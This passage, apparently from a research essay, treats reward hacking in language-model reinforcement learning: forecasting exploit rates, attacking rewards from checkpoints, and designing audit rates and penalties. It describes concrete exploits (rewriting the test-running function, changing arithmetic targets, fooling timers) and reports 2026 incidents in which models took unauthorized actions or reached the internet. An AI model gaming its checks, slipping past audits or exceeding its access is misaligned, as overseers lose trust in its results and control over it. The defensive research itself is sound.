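Jones and colleagues used an extreme-value method to predict the worst-case risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

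A developer could apply this to rewards by treating each training task as a prompt and each exploit as the behaviour. The developer might then be able to use attacks on 500 tasks to predict how exploitable the worst of 50,000 will be. Estimating p would take a lot of compute, though. In most of their experiments, the team could calculate p from the probability the model gave to one fixed answer. An exploit can take many forms, so the developer would have to sample each task repeatedly, as the team did in a smaller experiment with 100 to 500 answers per prompt.

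The method extrapolates to more prompts but not to more capable models. The constants a and b describe one model and one source of prompts, and Jones and colleagues assume that both stay fixed. A stronger model has its own constants, which can't be determined from the weaker model's line. Training also changes p for every task, so a forecast made from a snapshot of the policy goes out of date as the run proceeds.

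The method may still help a tester decide how to spend a budget. The team used it to choose between a cheap attacker with many attempts and an expensive one with few. They chose correctly in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. In cases where the difference was large, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

### Hiding the top rung

A tester can check whether a ladder of weaker models predicts a stronger model's results by holding out the strongest model available. The tester attacks the same frozen rewards with each weaker model, using the same instructions and budget, and records a forecast for the top model, with a margin of error, before the top model attacks the rewards. The forecast should be more accurate than assuming that the top model will do exactly as well as the one below it. The tester has to choose the type of curve beforehand, because many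 curves will fit three or four points but give different predictions for the next one.

Apparently nobody has published this check for the share of rewards that a stronger attacker can exploit. Deng and colleagues came closest. They predicted how a larger model would train from runs of a smaller one, but they used exploits that both models could already find. Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula on larger samples, and Jones and colleagues tested theirs on more prompts, but both kept the model the same.

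The results of Luo and colleagues happen to test how well extrapolation works for propensity. A rising curve fitted to the models up to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have predicted rates above 73% and 68% for their successors, but the actual rates were 11% and zero. That forecast would have overestimated the risk, whereas extrapolating across the phase transitions reported by Pan and colleagues would have underestimated it.

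One correct forecast would be weak evidence that a method works. Five of the nine proxies in Pan's experiments had no phase transition, so a method that could never predict one might still look good on more than half of them. If a method correctly predicted the strongest model's result for each of 20 independently chosen rewards, the tester could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 14% of similar rewards. That bound would apply only to a capability increase like the one tested, and the increase from today's best model to its successor could be larger.

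### What a forecast rate leaves out

Suppose the ladder passes this check. Three attackers, from weakest to strongest, have exploited 20%, 30% and 40% of a developer's rewards, and the forecast is that the trained policy will exploit 50%. At least a tenth of the rewards probably contain a flaw that the strongest attacker missed. The developer could respond by shortening the run, running more attacks or monitoring the training more closely. But the developer can't repair the flaws using the forecast alone, because it doesn't show which rewards are flawed or how the policy would exploit them.

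A steady rate is also less likely when many tasks share code. On KernelBench, for example, one new way to fool the timer could work on nearly all the tasks. The rate would stay close to zero for weaker models until some model discovered the trick, and would then jump.

Finally, an exploit rate counts every exploited reward equally, whether the model stored five answers in a table or broke into another company's servers. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have measured how often its models exploited their tests and extrapolated the trend accurately, but no one could have learned from the resulting percentage that Hugging Face needed protection.

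## Auditing the reward during the training run

Even if a developer forecasts that the finished policy will exploit half of its rewards, someone still has to find the exploits. If no existing model can find them, the policy itself may become the first optimizer able to do so, partway through its training. The developer can therefore stress-test the rewards during the training run.

### Attacking the reward from checkpoints

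The developer divides the run into stages and saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at the end of each stage. Testers then run a hacker-fixer loop in which the copy attacks the verifier with full access to the verifier's source code. Training continues from the same checkpoint with the repaired verifier. The attacks stay out of the training data so that the policy doesn't learn from them.

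The policy still becomes more capable than its attacker, but only by as much as it improves in one stage. The two-part exploit at first appears once in 10,000 attempts, so a short test will probably miss it. After the policy learns the first part, the rate rises to one in 100. At 256 attempts per training step, the exploit earns reward about two or three times per step. If the next checkpoint is five steps away, training will have rewarded the exploit about 13 times before the next test. If it is 100 steps away, the policy may already use the exploit habitually by then.

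Exploitation can become common between one test and the next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained two small models with 256 attempts per step and no audits at first. One model was exploiting its reward in 25% of attempts by step 32, and the other in 24% by step 80. A developer who tested every 100 steps would have caught both too late. Forecasts of when exploitation begins could help a developer decide when to test.

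Reward hacking can also spread slowly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to exploit the rewards unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

The group then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. The training mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look, so giving an earlier checkpoint the same instruction would have revealed most of these exploits. But two models showed some ability to replace a program's real functionality with a mock only after the training, and testing an earlier checkpoint would probably not have revealed this.

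The gap between checkpoints is small when stages are short, the policy learns slowly and the attacker's instructions and information give it a large advantage. The gap is larger when a new skill makes many exploits possible at once. Testing more often requires more attempts. Ten attacks of 3,000 attempts each would add about 50% to a run of 59,000 attempts.

### Checking a sample of rewarded attempts

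A developer can also look for exploits in the attempts that the policy already makes during training. Many tasks have a second verifier, such as a full test suite or a careful review by a judge model, that is more reliable than the one used for training but too slow or expensive to run on every attempt. The developer runs this stronger verifier on a sample of the attempts that passed the weaker one. An attempt that fails the second check loses its reward and may receive a penalty.

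This works like a ticket inspection. Let a be the reward for passing, b the reward for failing, c the reward for an exploit that an audit catches, and p the chance of an audit. Suppose an exploit always passes the weak verifier and always fails the strong one. Its average reward is

(1 − p)a + pc.

An honest attempt that solves the task with probability s earns sa + (1 − s)b on average. The exploit earns less than this only if

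p > (1 − s)(a − b) / (a − c).

In one environment that Li and colleagues used, a pass receives a reward of 3.5 and a fail receives 0.5. The table shows the audit rate above which exploitation no longer increases expected reward.

| Reward for a caught exploit | Policy never solves the task | Solves it 25% of the time | Solves it 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as failing | Never stops paying | 75% | 50% |
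| −2.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| −11.5 | 20% | 15% | 10% |

Hard tasks need the most audits because honest attempts at them get so little reward. If the developer audits a random third of the passes and gives caught exploits a reward of −2.5, an exploit still gets about 1.5 on average, much more than a policy that can't solve the task would get by failing honestly.

The usual training algorithm limits how far a large penalty can make up for very few audits, despite what the last row suggests, because a huge penalty also raises the standard deviation that the algorithm divides by. In a group of 16 attempts at the same problem, no attempt's weight can fall below −3.75, however large the penalty.

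Suppose four of the 16 attempts are exploits and the other 12 fail. Without an audit, each exploit gets a weight of about +1.68. If the developer audits the whole group and gives the exploits any reward below 0.5, their weight becomes −1.68. At an audit rate of 40%, the average weight is still positive, so training encourages the exploit.

Li and colleagues tried a 40% audit rate with a reward of −11.5 for caught exploits. By the simple formula, exploits should have earned −2.5 on average, far less than honest failures. But auditing whole groups did not suppress exploitation in either run. Auditing individual attempts suppressed it in one run, but exploitation rose to 13.7% in the other.

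### Choosing which attempts to audit

Li and colleagues' solution was to audit the groups with the fewest passes first. If k of the K attempts in a group pass, each pass gets a weight of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

In a group of 16 attempts, each passing attempt has a weight of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass and 0.56 if 12 pass. Checking a single attempt can therefore reverse the strongest reinforcement, while a group with 12 passes needs 12 checks, each with much less effect. The developer starts with the groups that have the fewest passes and works upwards until the audit budget runs out.

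They tested this on two existing tasks built to study exploitation. In the LeetCode task, a 4-billion-parameter model solves programming problems and can cheat by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests. In Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model has to combine given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by changing the target. The strong verifier was the real test suite in the first task and a check against the original numbers and target in the second.

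Each auditing method had three runs. Every run started from a model that already exploited the reward in about a quarter of its attempts, and lasted 40 steps. On LeetCode, the audit budget was 33% of the passes, and a caught exploit received a reward of −2.5.

| LeetCode audit method | Exploits in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| No audits | 53.4% |
| Random individual attempts | 45.6–55.8% |
| Random groups | 36.3–51.7% |
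| Groups with fewest passes first | Near zero |

Targeted audits suppressed exploitation within about ten steps. Random audits with the same penalty barely helped, as the simple calculation predicts. Targeted audits also used about half as many checks as random audits, because the budget was a share of all passes and there were fewer passes once exploitation stopped.

Even targeted audits needed a minimum budget. They still worked when they covered 20% of passes, but at 10%, exploitation ended above 40% in both runs. A penalty of −11.5 at the 10% budget suppressed exploitation for about 15 steps before it returned.

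An audit should suppress exploits without stopping the policy from learning to solve the tasks. On LeetCode, targeted and random audits led to similar accuracy on new problems, but this is weak evidence because accuracy there hardly changed even when exploitation was widespread. On Countdown-Code, targeted audits used 28% as many checks as a full audit and led to accuracy within about two percentage points of it in each of three runs.

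The choice of which attempts to audit matters beyond its effect on the average reward. Li and colleagues audited a random 28% of Countdown-Code passes and increased the penalty so that its average matched that of a full audit. They also left out the division by the standard deviation, which would have limited the penalty. This method reduced exploits to below 1% too, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with targeted audits. The full audit did much better with the same average update, so the loss seems to come from randomness in which exploits the audits caught.

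Before starting a stage, a developer can estimate whether an audit plan will work. Li and colleagues applied each plan to the starting model's attempts at about 1,000 problems and added up the weights that the exploits would receive. A negative total should mean that training will discourage exploitation. The sign of the total correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions they had recorded beforehand. The size of the total was less useful, because one plan with a more negative total worked worse. They did not compare these predictions with a simpler rule, and they tested them on only two tasks and similar audit plans.

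### When the strong verifier is wrong

All these calculations assume that the strong verifier rejects the exploit. If it misses a particular exploit every time, that exploit earns reward *a* on every attempt, whatever the audit rate or penalty. Auditing more often can't help and may make the problem worse.

Suppose that, in the earlier group of four exploits and 12 failures, the strong verifier catches three of the exploits and misses the fourth. Without an audit, each exploit has a weight of about 1.68. With an audit, the three caught exploits get −1.75, but the missed one rises to 2.25 because the penalties lower the group average. The audit therefore trains the policy towards exploits that the strong verifier misses. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the strong verifier, because training reinforces the attempts that keep their reward.

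Li and colleagues treat the strong verifier as reliable and warn that blind spots in it would have this effect. The assumption suited their tasks, especially Countdown-Code, where there is little room for error in checking an arithmetic expression against the original problem. The strong verifiers also took few resources to run, so the experiments don't cover a verifier that is resource-intensive or imperfect. Li and colleagues show how to use a sound verifier efficiently, but they don't show how to get one.

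A developer training a frontier policy on software tasks has no verifier as dependable. Even a full test suite is a proxy, as Rajan's attacks on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro showed, and a judge model may be no more capable than the policy. To know that the strong verifier is sound, the developer would again have to solve the coverage problem by showing that the verifier rejects every exploit the policy could find.

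The audit still helps the developer. A slower verifier can run many more inputs, compare results with a reference solution or give a judge much more time than if it had to check every attempt. An exploit then survives only if it passes both verifiers, and probably fewer exploits do. Developers can also save old attempts and check them again when they have a better verifier.

A developer can also keep one check out of the reward and use it only to decide when to pause training. The policy then gets no direct reward for evading that check. EleutherAI's problems come with a separate "secure" verifier for this purpose, and the group tracks the difference between its scores and those of the exploitable verifier. This difference overstates exploitation because it also includes honest programs with bugs that the exploitable verifier misses. If the developer repairs the reward until the separate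 check stops raising alarms, that check gradually becomes part of what the policy is trained to satisfy.

### Whether training can undo an exploit

The main objection to auditing during a run is that training may reinforce an exploit before anyone detects it. Finding the exploit in a test before the run prevents this, whereas developers who find it in an audit have to undo whatever training has already reinforced.

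The audit results are somewhat encouraging. On LeetCode, the model exploited the reward on 14.9% of new problems before the audits began and on at most 0.3% after 40 steps of targeted audits. Attempts to replace the testing function also nearly disappeared, even in programs that solved the problem correctly. With random group audits, however, 84% to 95% of programs contained such an attempt by the end of training.

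Withholding the reward from caught exploits was less dependable than penalizing them. In three runs, Li and colleagues audited every pass and gave caught exploits the same reward as an honest failure. Exploitation ended at 21%, 1% and 8%. Some correct programs also tried to replace the testing function, and rewarding those programs may have sustained the behavior. When caught exploits received −2.5 instead, auditing every pass eliminated exploitation.

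Exploitation also seems harder to reduce when audits start late. When targeted audits with a 20% budget began at step 80, exploitation fell below 0.3% in two runs. In a pilot that began at step 120 with the same budget, it was still 31% in the last ten steps. This is only one pilot, but a plausible explanation is that as an exploit spreads, it appears in groups where most attempts pass, which targeted audits check last.

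Even successful suppression may be temporary. The experiments lasted 40 steps, and the exploit returned after the heavy penalty, so a low rate midway through a run doesn't prove that the exploit is gone for good. The rates also measure only how often the model tends to use the exploit, so it may still be able to do so when a later reward favors it.

Repairing one reward also may not undo what the policy has learned about cheating in general. After training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B used exploits of other kinds in about 25% of cases without being told to, according to EleutherAI. Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5% of cases, although the two models did about equally well when told to look for exploits. The training used examples instead of rewards, so the habit may spread more or less under reinforcement learning than it did here.

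The most reliable way to undo reinforcement of an exploit is to return to a checkpoint saved before it happened, repair the reward, and repeat the stage. The developer loses the compute spent since that checkpoint. The developer also needs to know when the exploit first earned reward, and can find out by running the new check on stored attempts. A later checkpoint may still contain the exploit. Returning to a checkpoint also can't undo harm outside the training environment or remove the effects of data the policy has already produced for other models.

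### What developers did and proposed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted reinforcement learning during 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, August 2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards and the models' behaviour in smaller runs.

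OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system that works somewhat like a budgeted audit. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and send suspicious cases to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system raises its most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. The investigators look for actions such as unauthorized access and data theft, so they could miss a wrong program that passes its tests.

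Anthropic intervened in the environments that supply the rewards. In late August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused pre-release models' training in higher-risk environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the pause followed three incidents the company had disclosed in July. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to monitor the environments and modified it so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade it. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the report, but some environments were still waiting for manual review.

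In a September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It also said reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October with no internet access for these runs, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. This is close to a checkpoint attack, but it tested the environment's isolation rather than the reward.

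OpenAI has proposed more ambitious measures than it has reported taking. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that the run's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields.

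Under the accompanying guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should have both AI agents and people review training data, and should adjust graders to penalize attempts to exploit the environment. They should also use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes and other systems around the model. A developer could use the same checkpoints to attack the rewards.

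Other guidelines would make problems discovered late easier to deal with. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, lists analysis of earlier runs and the ability to return to an earlier state. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring other models.

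By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviews happen between phases of development, so they don't by themselves ensure that anyone attacks the reward at checkpoints during a run.

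Outside assessors may provide better evidence. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine checkpoints and training data to assess whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developer's intentions. It plans to publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

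At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the six-week delay to training was a precaution, not a response to a particular risk. A delay gives testers more time to attack the rewards, but they can only use existing models to do so.

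Some developers may have much simpler flaws to fix first. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) claim in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 models leaked information through their version histories. Their post doesn't explain how they got this figure. They plan to place teams inside Chinese AI companies to find and repair such environments. Finding such a leak doesn't require a stronger optimizer, so the developer could remove it before training begins.
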